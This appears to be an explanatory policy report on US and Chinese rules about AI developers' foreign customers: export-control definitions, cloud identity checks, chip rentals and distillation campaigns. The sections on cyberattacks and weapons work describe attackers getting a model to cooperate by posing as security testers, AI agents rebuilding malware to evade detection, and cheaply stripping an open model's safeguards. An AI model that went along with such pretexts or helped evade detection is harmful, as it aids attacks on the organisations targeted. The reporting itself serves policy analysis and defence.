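# What governments require of AI developers that serve foreign customers: identity checks, reports and licences in the United States, China and elsewhere

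## What can a government ask an AI developer to do about its foreign customers?

Depending on the rule, an AI developer may have to find out who a foreign customer is, tell the authorities about that customer, file papers before a transfer, or wait for permission. Since 2021 several governments have proposed such rules, adopted some and withdrawn others. The rules cover the sale of access to foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that people can put to many uses. Companies sell this access across borders much as they sell email or data storage. The most capable foundation models of their time are called frontier models.

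In the United States, many of these rules belong to export control, the law that determines which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may receive them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export control for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations. Those regulations mostly cover the movement of items, so they are hard to apply to a model that stays on a server in Virginia and answers a question from Indonesia. Much of the legal argument over AI exports comes from this difficulty.

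### What the customer gets

The simplest purchase is API access, the use of a model over a network. The customer sends a question or a document, and the provider's machines run the model and return an answer. The customer never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Much of the argument in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) depends on this fact. The provider can log what the customer sends, refuse a request, or close the account.

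A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. As Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy. The developer can't stop that person from using the copy by closing an account. Developers of open-weight models publish their weights for anyone to download, so they may have no list of customers to check.

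A customer can also rent computing power from an infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) provider and use it with its own model or data. The provider rents out processors over a network and may know little about what runs on them. BIS issued its first letter on cloud computing in response to questions from a company, which told the agency that a provider "has no visibility" into the customer's application (BIS, 2009).

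One of these purchases can partly substitute for another. A customer with only API access can ask a model a very large number of questions and train a second model on the answers, a technique called distillation. This can give the customer some of the first model's abilities without its weights.

### From a check to a ban

Governments have a fairly small stock of duties to choose from. In rough order of severity:

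- A know-your-customer (KYC) check obliges a company to establish who a customer is, and often who owns it. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an American rule on chips in force since 19 November 2026, data centres and chip exporters must look for owners in China and certain other countries.
- Record-keeping means storing what the check turned up. A cloud company might, for instance, have to hold each foreign customer's name and payment details for some years in case investigators want them.
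- A notification duty obliges the company to tell the government something, without needing its consent. Under the same American rule, an exporter may send advanced chips to a US-headquartered company's site in Indonesia without a licence, provided that it reports the transaction.
- Registration before export puts the paperwork first: a Chinese developer, for example, files the details of a transfer with the authorities before making it.
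- A licence requirement stops the transfer until the government permits it. An exporter now needs a licence to ship the same chips to an Indonesian-owned buyer.
- A prohibition leaves nothing to apply for. In 2009 one of the standing permissions for exporting computers came with a condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use the machines, even remotely.

The ordering is only rough. A licence that officials never grant amounts to a ban. A licence requirement can also act as a ban when the company cannot tell which customers it covers. After a June 2026 Commerce Department order on access by foreign nationals, for example, Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone because, as Rozenshtein notes, it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

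A government can also simply permit reporting, which is milder than any of these measures. In June 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced a bill whose reporting provision would allow, but not require, cloud providers to tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse, according to IANS (2026), in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*. Gottheimer complained that China could get round export controls by "simply renting what they can't buy".

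### Who owes the duty, and to which government

A government can place the burden on the model developer, the IaaS provider or the chip exporter, and the choice matters because each knows different things about the customer. A developer that sells API access has the customer's account and can read the prompts. An IaaS provider knows who pays for the machines and how many they use. A chip exporter knows who bought the hardware but may not know who will rent time on it two years later. A large technology company can have more than one of these roles.

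A home-country duty is one that a developer's own government imposes on its dealings abroad. For example, an American company must follow American export controls whether or not the customer's government cares. A host-country duty comes from the government of the place where the customers are. If Indonesia required every foreign company offering a chatbot to Indonesians to appoint a representative in Jakarta, American and Chinese developers would both owe that host-country duty. A developer can owe both kinds of duty at once, and meeting its home-country duties does not satisfy its host-country ones.

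American law still applies to American technology, such as chips, after it has left the country. A Malaysian company that runs a data centre in Malaysia may need a licence from BIS before it transfers or repurposes certain processors, even though neither the company nor its customers are based in the United States. This requirement applies because of the hardware, and there is no comparable requirement for a model's answers.

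### What counts as an export

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) gives the American definition of an export. Its first part covers the ordinary meaning, an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", so emailing a file abroad counts.

Under the second limb, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer born in India later became an Indonesian citizen and reads controlled designs in California, the release counts as an export to Indonesia. The rule does not apply to releases to US citizens or lawful permanent residents. The definition also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, as distinct from the source code that programmers write.

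The answer then depends on what counts as a "release". Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange such material in speech or writing. Using a password to cause a release requires the same authorisation as an export. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS said when explaining the 2016 rules that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release.

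Whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Most of the dispute about AI models is about the earlier question of whether there has been an export at all.

### The cloud-computing opinions

BIS took its position on rented computing before anyone was selling access to large language models. In October 2008 a company asked whether renting out computing capacity over the internet fell under the export regulations. The agency replied in January 2009 that it did not, since the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask a customer's nationality. It was also not the exporter of any results the customer took home, because the customer got the main benefit of sending them abroad. BIS held that even the ban on five nationalities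 did not apply where a cloud spreads work over many machines and nobody can tell which one a given user is on.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), the agency used the same logic in January 2011 to conclude that a cloud provider needs no deemed-export licence for the foreign IT administrators who look after its systems.

BIS then addressed software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which concerned an online store whose customers ran programs on its servers instead of downloading them. BIS concluded that a foreign user who sends data to an American server and gets processed data back has not received an export of the software. The inquirer had asked specifically about certain restricted encryption programs and about foreign government users. Even in those cases, BIS saw "no basis for a license requirement" as long as the program stayed on a server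 in the United States. DeButts (2014) thought the opinion completed BIS's guidance for companies selling software as a service.

Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* objected that the foreign customer uses the program exactly as if it were on a local hard drive. That objection is fair if the law is meant to deny people a capability. But Villasenor (2016), in *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing*, better described the law as it stands, explaining that export control primarily addresses movement, while security and privacy rules address access.

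Morgan Lewis (2014) warned that cloud companies could fall outside the exemption without noticing. Sending a customer non-public software or unpublished manuals can be an export, and so can giving technical advice on how to use the service. Even if it exports nothing, a provider needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly assist certain missile programmes or chemical or biological weapons work, and "knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability. Treasury sanctions are separate and can apply to services themselves; those on Russia already cover some cloud services. BIS issues an advisory opinion to one company, based on the facts that company gave, and can reconsider it.

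The reasoning about the 2014 storefront also applies to a language model. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and only prompts and answers pass between the developer and the customer, so nobody has exported the model. Ordinary export control has therefore not restricted most model access. In Rozenshtein's reading, this is why the House of Representatives saw a need in January 2026 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export jurisdiction to remote use of controlled technology from abroad.

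There are two serious arguments for getting around this reading. The first is that access may be a kind of release if a customer can reconstruct part of a model by questioning it, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled person can, with effort, work back from it to source code. The second argument, which Rozenshtein raises, concerns the model's answers rather than the model itself. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and an answer that helped someone build a controlled cyberweapon could meet that definition. BIS wrote in 2014 that "there may be export of technology" where there is no export of software. This second argument seems stronger, but it covers particular dangerous answers and gives little support for controlling a whole model,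 most of whose output has nothing to do with controlled items.

### A company in Jakarta

If an Indonesian-owned software company in Jakarta buys API access to a closed American model, the developer is not exporting the model and needs no export licence, as BIS interprets its rules. The developer must still comply with Treasury sanctions and the rule against knowingly helping with weapons work, and it may run KYC checks voluntarily. Indonesia could also impose duties of its own. BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells it that some activity now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes such letters as fairly regular in the chip trade with China. It is unsettled whether one can lawfully cover API access.

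A year later the Jakarta company negotiates for the weights and installs them on its own servers. Sending the file out of the United States is a transmission in the ordinary sense of the definition, but the developer would ordinarily need no licence today. In January 2025 BIS announced a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. It never enforced the control, and in November 2026 it deleted the entry from the control list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). BIS could still send an "is informed" letter, and would be on firmer ground than before because a file has left the country. If anyone could already download the weights, the exception for published material would probably take them out of the regulations altogether. If the developer were Chinese, this kind of transfer could trigger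 a duty to register before export.

The company then finds its servers too small and rents chips. If the chips are in the United States, the 2009 opinion still applies because the IaaS provider is selling a service. If they are in a data centre outside Jakarta, an exporter first had to send them there. Since November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, unless the chips go to a US-headquartered company and the exporter reports them. The Jakarta company doesn't have to apply for anything, but it may find fewer chips to rent.

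The answer could change if a Chinese group bought the company. An exporter who knows that a data centre abroad will supply large amounts of computing power to a business with a Chinese parent now needs a licence for the chips, whatever country the data centre is in. If the chips are already installed when the takeover happens, the data centre's owner or operator may have to apply. BIS (2026) presented this as bringing the treatment of remote access closer to that of physical shipment. The legal basis for the requirement is still the movement or transfer of a chip, so Wiley (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, judged that the agency had materially narrowed its old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it. The company could keep buying answers through the API, which the November rule does not cover.

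## Why do governments want to know who uses a model abroad?

The software company in Jakarta can buy answers from an American model without either government learning of the sale. Officials in Washington and Beijing have given several reasons for wanting to know about such customers or to turn some away. A customer might use a model to break into computer networks or design weapons. It might also train a rival model on the answers, rent chips that it is not allowed to buy, or acquire technology that the seller's government wants to keep in the country.

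A criminal in Ohio can do as much damage as one in Minsk by using a model for hacking or weapons work. A duty based on these harms should therefore depend on how people use the model, and applying it only to foreigners is hard to justify.

Commercial or national advantage is a different kind of reason. If a Chinese laboratory trains an ordinary office assistant on an American model's answers, nobody gets hurt, but American officials still object. They care about who owns the customer and how much it takes, which points towards ownership checks and licences that depend on the buyer's country. Most of the official reasons mix harm and advantage:

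| Reason | Harm or advantage | What officials would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Harm | What the customer is doing, and which accounts belong together |
| Weapons and intelligence work for rival states | Harm, and military advantage | The customer's real employer and the final user |
| Distillation | Mostly advantage; harm if the copy lacks safeguards | Who controls the accounts and how much they take |
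| Renting chips abroad | Mostly advantage | The ultimate owner and the amount of computing power |
| China's controls on technology leaving the country | Both | The recipient, its country and the intended use |

### Cyberattacks

A capable model can let a small team of attackers do the work of a large one. The best-known case dates from September 2025, when Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, detected an espionage operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets, and Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted through the stolen data.

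Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence Claude worked for one to four hours, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. Although this saved the attackers a lot of labour, Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins. Some of the passwords in Claude's results didn't work, and some of the discoveries it labelled important were public information, so the attackers had to check its output.

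A customer check might have helped here. The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to be testing defences for legitimate cybersecurity firms. A real firm of that kind has a registered name and clients who have agreed to the tests, and a provider could ask for both. But Anthropic detected the attackers from their sustained pattern of activity, and it needed another ten days to map the operation.

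Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a later espionage operation whose methods matched public reporting on the Russian hacking group Midnight Blizzard. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. When security products detected its malware, AI agents rebuilt the malware until it went undetected.

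Anthropic concluded that investigators can no longer tell who is behind an attack from its sophistication, because individuals now run campaigns that recently required a skilled team. This makes information about the account more valuable to investigators, but that information can also mislead them. In the same series of cases, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others, so even a perfect identity check on that account would have identified the company they stole from.

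An account's activity may be a better guide to risk than its user's identity. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that the most dangerous users stood out more by how they orchestrated the model's work than by their technical skill. A provider can see this in its logs without checking a user's passport.

Officials became more worried in 2026 because of Mythos, a class of Anthropic models with unusually strong hacking abilities. The Commerce Department's June order on access by foreign nationals covered Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. A week later the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*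 (2026) reported that Mythos's abilities had also worried Beijing.

The case for these restrictions rests on what the models can do. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos in the period it reviewed. Safeguards and restricted access may partly explain this, so the finding doesn't prove that concerns about misuse were misplaced.

Other developers may soon give away the same abilities that customer checks are meant to control. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of Chinese AI models. They cited an American developer's finding that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Americans had considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. The committees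 added that anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also pointed to break-ins at several large South Korean banks that autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. Customer checks don't work for open-weight models, because nobody has a list of who uses the downloaded weights. If five months is typical, checks on closed models do little more than give defenders some time to repair their systems.

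### Weapons and intelligence work

Governments also fear that a rival's armed forces will use a commercial model to develop weapons faster. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes six such cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

In one of the Chinese cases, a researcher used Claude to build about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker. Account data and flagged content linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences. Another user in China posed as an equipment manufacturer in the American defence sector while drafting a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system, apparently for the Chinese navy. Asking for company documents would have tested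 that claim.

The Yemeni group came closest to building a weapon. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human engineers to write guidance software, and test-fired a rocket. The test appears to have failed, because the group returned to Claude within hours to ask why.

It is hard to say how much these people gained. They already had expertise and hardware. The Yemeni group had built simulation tools that work without Claude, and the radar researcher was running a second model on an internal network. Losing an account would have slowed them, but probably not for long.

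Knowing who a user is sometimes reveals little, too. A Russian freelance team building an attack-drone swarm had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary civilian jobs. In the other Russian case, a procurement manager asked for price quotes, supplier lists and tender documents that each looked routine. Anthropic saw the military purpose only when it looked at the requests alongside the customers they were for.

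The most persuasive argument for customer checks comes from biology. Anthropic's automated filters blocked a request for help with a grant application on making a virus more transmissible. The planned location of the work, a military research institute, helped prompt a deeper investigation. In two other cases, researchers redesigned toxins with Claude's help. The filters mostly let them continue, as Anthropic intended, because similar research produces painkillers. Filters cannot determine a scientist's intentions from a technical question, and the company concluded that it would need "account and institutional signals" to decide whom to trust with such work.

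Banning whole institutions would be a crude way to act on those signals. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Checking each laboratory and granting it access for a stated purpose would do less damage to that work, but it would be less effective than a ban at stopping a laboratory that lies.

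Reports to government could be useful even where blocking fails. Investigators have traditionally pieced together foreign weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, but a model provider may see the design work as it happens. Anthropic shared many of its findings with the authorities, but it chose which cases to share. A notification duty would remove that choice, but it would also send officials information about many people who have done nothing wrong.

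### Distillation

A developer that distils another company's model can save time, money and computing power. American officials argue that Chinese companies do this covertly, and so catch up without paying for the research. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes him as writing of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

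Anthropic published the most detailed numbers that September. It counted exchanges, each a request and the model's answer. The periods differ greatly in length, so the daily averages, calculated here from Anthropic's totals, are fairer to compare.

| Company | Exchanges counted | Period in 2026 | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
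| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic attributed the largest campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba. At the campaign's peak, they made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, mainly to collect Claude's step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the transcripts to help train three versions of its Qwen models.

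The totals are harder to interpret because Alibaba also used Claude for its own research and programming, and some accounts in its network carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions to particular companies, but a shared network makes it harder to assign every exchange to a company.

Some of the traffic came from people who did not know they were using Claude. Over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as if its Kimi model had written them. One of these customers, whom Anthropic thought likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. DeepSeek likewise relayed requests from someone working with data from a Russian defence agency. An American company can therefore serve a foreign military user who never tried to become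 its customer, and it would have to know who its customers' customers are to find out.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI backed the accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They also thought that the Chinese government likely knew about the extraction, which is a weaker claim than saying that it ordered it.

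The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. Neither American model can have helped to train the original R1, though the agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind.

China's Ministry of Commerce had already rejected the charge in July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's new Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), the spokesperson said that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. But DeepSeek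 could apparently collect 12 million exchanges in two weeks, which weakens that argument.

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the September advisory within a day, according to Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It accused Washington of smearing "common practices" and trying to preserve an American monopoly in computing power and data, according to CTILS's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*. In July it had promised "all measures necessary" to defend Chinese interests, and by mid-September China was warning of "countermeasures", according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). An American rule against Chinese customers could therefore lead China to retaliate against American companies that have nothing to do with distillation.

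The ministry has a point that distillation is common practice. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, notes that every AI laboratory uses it, and that American ones distil Chinese open-weight models. But a company that publishes its weights permits others to use them within the terms of the licence, whereas Anthropic bars users in China, and the accused companies allegedly gained access with false identities and stolen payment cards. Fedasiuk recommends that Washington punish the fraud but not distillation itself.

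How much the Chinese companies gained is much less certain than how many queries they sent. Fedasiuk argues that distillation helped them start building reasoning models, but that R1's efficiency gains came mainly from a change in its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. On this view, stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it. Anthropic answers that in its own experiments, distillation gave significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

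The finished models also provide some evidence of distillation. The software company Graphistry found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 gave wrong answers similar to those of two American models and suggested that it might be a distillation of both, according to International Business Times' *U.S. Companies Claim China Is Using Their Tech To Build AI Models* (2026). But models can also pick up the same mistakes from shared public data. A proper test would train the same model with and without the harvested answers. Until someone does that for a Chinese model, the agencies' phrase "critical core" is stronger than the public evidence supports.

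The argument so far is mostly about advantage, but Kratsios also raised a concern about harm, saying that distilled models can lose the original's safeguards, according to RTTNews' *Concerns raised over AI model theft campaigns linked to China*. Anthropic's experiments lend this some support. A model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges collected from the original had little to do with either subject. The danger depends on what the copy can do and who can get it, so it would be the same if an American company had made the copy.

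Identity checks would make distillation harder. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, which a serious check might have caught. Reports would help expose distillation spread over several providers. The agencies say that Chinese companies divide their requests this way to avoid notice, so each provider sees only a part. The agencies urged American companies to share what they know, and a bipartisan bill proposed in July would make sharing easier by relaxing antitrust law. None of these measures would catch a laboratory that buys saved conversations from a data vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

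### Renting chips abroad

American export controls keep the best chips out of China to limit the computing power its developers can use for training. Chinese developers can get around that limit by renting the same chips in Malaysia, as Gottheimer complained. BIS's November 2026 rule partly addresses this gap.

The reasoning is sound, but there is much less public evidence on the amounts involved than there is for distillation. AsiaOne reports that the chip controls have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead and that Chinese companies are finding workarounds. China's draft export rules provide simplified licensing for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres overseas, which suggests that Beijing expects them to do so.

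Checking the buyer works better here than it does for hacking. Training a frontier model takes many chips for weeks or months, so a provider can focus on its largest customers and ask who ultimately owns them, without reading anyone's prompts. The check will miss a developer that splits its work among several front companies, unless providers also report large rentals to an agency that can compare them.

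The underlying concern is national advantage. American officials worry about military uses of Chinese models, but a rule based on computing power treats a Chinese translation service and a Chinese weapons laboratory alike if they rent the same number of chips. Chip controls also give companies short of computing power more reason to turn to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. Tighter chip controls can therefore put more pressure on the controls meant to prevent distillation.

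### China's reasons

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission. In official answers published in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson gave safety as the first reason. The spokesperson warned that governments, terrorists or other non-state groups could obtain AI that writes and alters malicious code and use it against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. This is similar to the American argument about Mythos.

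Governments also worry that models could leak sensitive data. China's draft export controls would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). A model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data, and a foreign owner with the weights could search for those parts at leisure and unobserved.

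Chinese commentators have also spoken openly about competitive advantage. Cui Fan, a trade professor, told Global Times that the list protects the country's economic and technological interests and keeps its frontier technologies from being "cherry-picked" by others. Officially, the revision of the list does not target any particular country.

The exemptions suggest that Beijing cares more about controlling technology than about what individual foreign users do. AsiaOne reports that the draft exempts access through APIs, websites and apps, as well as technology that is already public. A hacker abroad can still use a Chinese model online or download an older one. Chinese developers can also keep winning foreign customers, which is another government aim. The House committees quote a State Council directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". This could change,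 since Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

For now the ministry mainly wants information. While the draft is under discussion, exporters of the listed technologies must register each transfer beforehand. Under MOFCOM's formal announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), they give the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. The spokesperson said the ministry wants to gauge demand for these exports and guard against possible risks. It will have this information before it decides which transfers to restrict.

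## What did the United States first propose between 2021 and 2025, and why was it dropped?

The US government was trying to collect information about foreign customers more than five years before China's announcement of October 2026. Between January 2021 and January 2025, two presidents signed orders on the subject and the Commerce Department published two proposed rules and one finished rule, but very little of this was ever binding on companies.

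None of the five measures would have affected the simplest kind of sale, API access, so the software company in Jakarta could have kept buying it from an American developer without anyone having to check who it was. The government was focused on people who rent computers, train very large models, or want a copy of the weights.

| Measure | Who would have had to act | Threshold | What became of it |
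|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984, January 2021 | IaaS providers, once Commerce had written the rules | None | Apparently still in force, but without final rules |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Developers, owners of large clusters, and IaaS providers whose foreign customers train large models | Usually 10^26 operations | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Proposed rule on cloud customers, January 2024 | IaaS providers and their foreign resellers | None for identity checks; left open for training reports | Commerce never finished it |
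| Proposed rule on developer reports, September 2024 | Developers and owners of large clusters | 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second | Commerce never finished it |
| AI Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Exporters of closed model weights and of chips | 10^26 operations for weights | BIS gave up enforcement in May 2025 and deleted the weights entry in November 2026 |

### Identifying the people who rent servers

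President Trump signed the first order on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. It is about hacking and does not mention AI. The White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021) describes foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them, then move to new ones and destroy the evidence before investigators can obtain it through legal process. Resellers abroad make this easier because hackers can rent from them without dealing with the American provider.

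The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose regulations requiring IaaS providers to verify the identity of every foreign person who opens an account. Providers would have to record the customer's name, address, national identification number, means of payment, email address and telephone number. They would also have to log the IP addresses from which the customer managed the account, with the date and time of each visit. The requirements had no size threshold and covered free trials.

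The order also provided for two "special measures". The Secretary could forbid or restrict accounts for people in a country where a significant number of customers or resellers were involved in hacking, or for a particular foreign person. The Secretary could not use either measure until 180 days after the identity rules became final.

The order would impose no duties on companies until Commerce wrote the regulations, though Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security adviser, said that it "closes a longstanding, critical, security loophole" in American cloud services (O'Brien (2021)). The law firm Wiley warned in its alert *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* that the order could expand the government's ability to monitor and track people who use internet services.

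The 180 days ran out in July 2021. That September the department asked the public how to carry out the task and received 21 comments, later summarised in BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Commenters reported that cloud companies had no standard set of questions for new customers but normally took an email address and a payment method. Most expected new requirements to be a burden, and many worried about the cost. Some thought that skilled hackers would evade any identity check. Others predicted that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to cloud companies based outside the United States. Commenters also raised concerns about conflict with privacy law in the European Union and California.

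Industry was divided. Many commenters supported record-keeping across a wide range of services, and some urged the department to allow no exemptions. The worry about evasion was fair, but it is partly an argument for stricter checks, because the Alibaba-linked accounts that Anthropic later found would have passed a check that asked only for an email address and a card.

### Two reporting duties in Order 14110

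President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 extended the proposals to AI. Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) created separate reporting requirements for AI developers and infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers, based on different laws.

The legal basis for the developers' reports was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry to judge whether it can supply the country's defence. A company building a powerful enough foundation model had to report its training plans, who owned and held the model's weights, and how it protected them. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until Commerce chose its own criteria, these rules covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological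 sequences such as DNA. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

Biden based the requirements for IaaS providers on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Trump had used the same law in 2021. Providers would have to report whenever a foreign person did business with them to train a large model that could be useful for hacking. They would have to name the person, disclose the training run, and cut off foreign resellers that did not send them the same information.

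It is difficult to predict whan unfinished model will be good at hacking, so the order used computing power as a substitute. Until Commerce decided otherwise, the order covered a model if its training both required more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A provider could apply this test without knowing the model's purpose.

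Commerce moved much faster this time. On 26 January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. Answering it appears to be the only reporting duty from this period that companies carried out. Three days later the department published its proposed rule on cloud customers, three years after Trump's order called for one.

### What the January 2024 proposal asked of cloud companies

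The proposal combined both presidents' instructions in one set of rules. Every IaaS provider would have had to write a customer identification programme, a document setting out how it collects, checks and stores information about its customers. Each year it would have had to update the programme, certify to the department that it had done so, and state in the certification how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer.

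The proposal would have required all customers, including Americans, to give their name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. Providers would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers only. Trump's order had also listed a national identification number, but the department dropped it because public comments persuaded it that checking these numbers would be too burdensome.

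Collecting data from everyone is hard to avoid, since a provider cannot tell who is foreign until it asks. But this partly supports Wiley's concern about monitoring, because a measure against foreign hackers would have required providers to question every American who rents a server. The department partly recognised the problem and asked for comments on whether providers should have to delete the data once they had established that an account was wholly American.

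When the customer was a company, the provider also had to identify each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who exercised substantial control over the company or owned at least 25 per cent of it. If five investors in Jakarta each held a fifth of a company, none would meet the ownership threshold, and the provider would have to work out whether any of them exercised substantial control.

Providers could choose their own methods, with or without identity documents, as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. If they couldn't verify someone, they might refuse the account or watch it more closely while they kept trying. They would keep the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account, so that law enforcement could obtain them if the account came under suspicion.

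The proposal also required foreign resellers to run equivalent programmes. An American provider with evidence that a reseller was not doing so had to end the relationship within 30 days. Foreign subsidiaries of American providers did not count as American providers under the proposal. Commenters had argued in 2021 that including them would go beyond Trump's order. This left a large gap, because an American cloud company's subsidiary in Singapore, running its own servers, could apparently have accepted a customer without any of these checks.

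A provider could also be exempted from the identity rules by persuading the Secretary that it already had a good programme for preventing abuse. According to the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, the Secretary would consider how well the provider detected suspicious activity, whether it cooperated with law enforcement, and whether it joined industry efforts to share data. This was a sensible alternative because an account's activity often reveals more than its owner's identity documents do.

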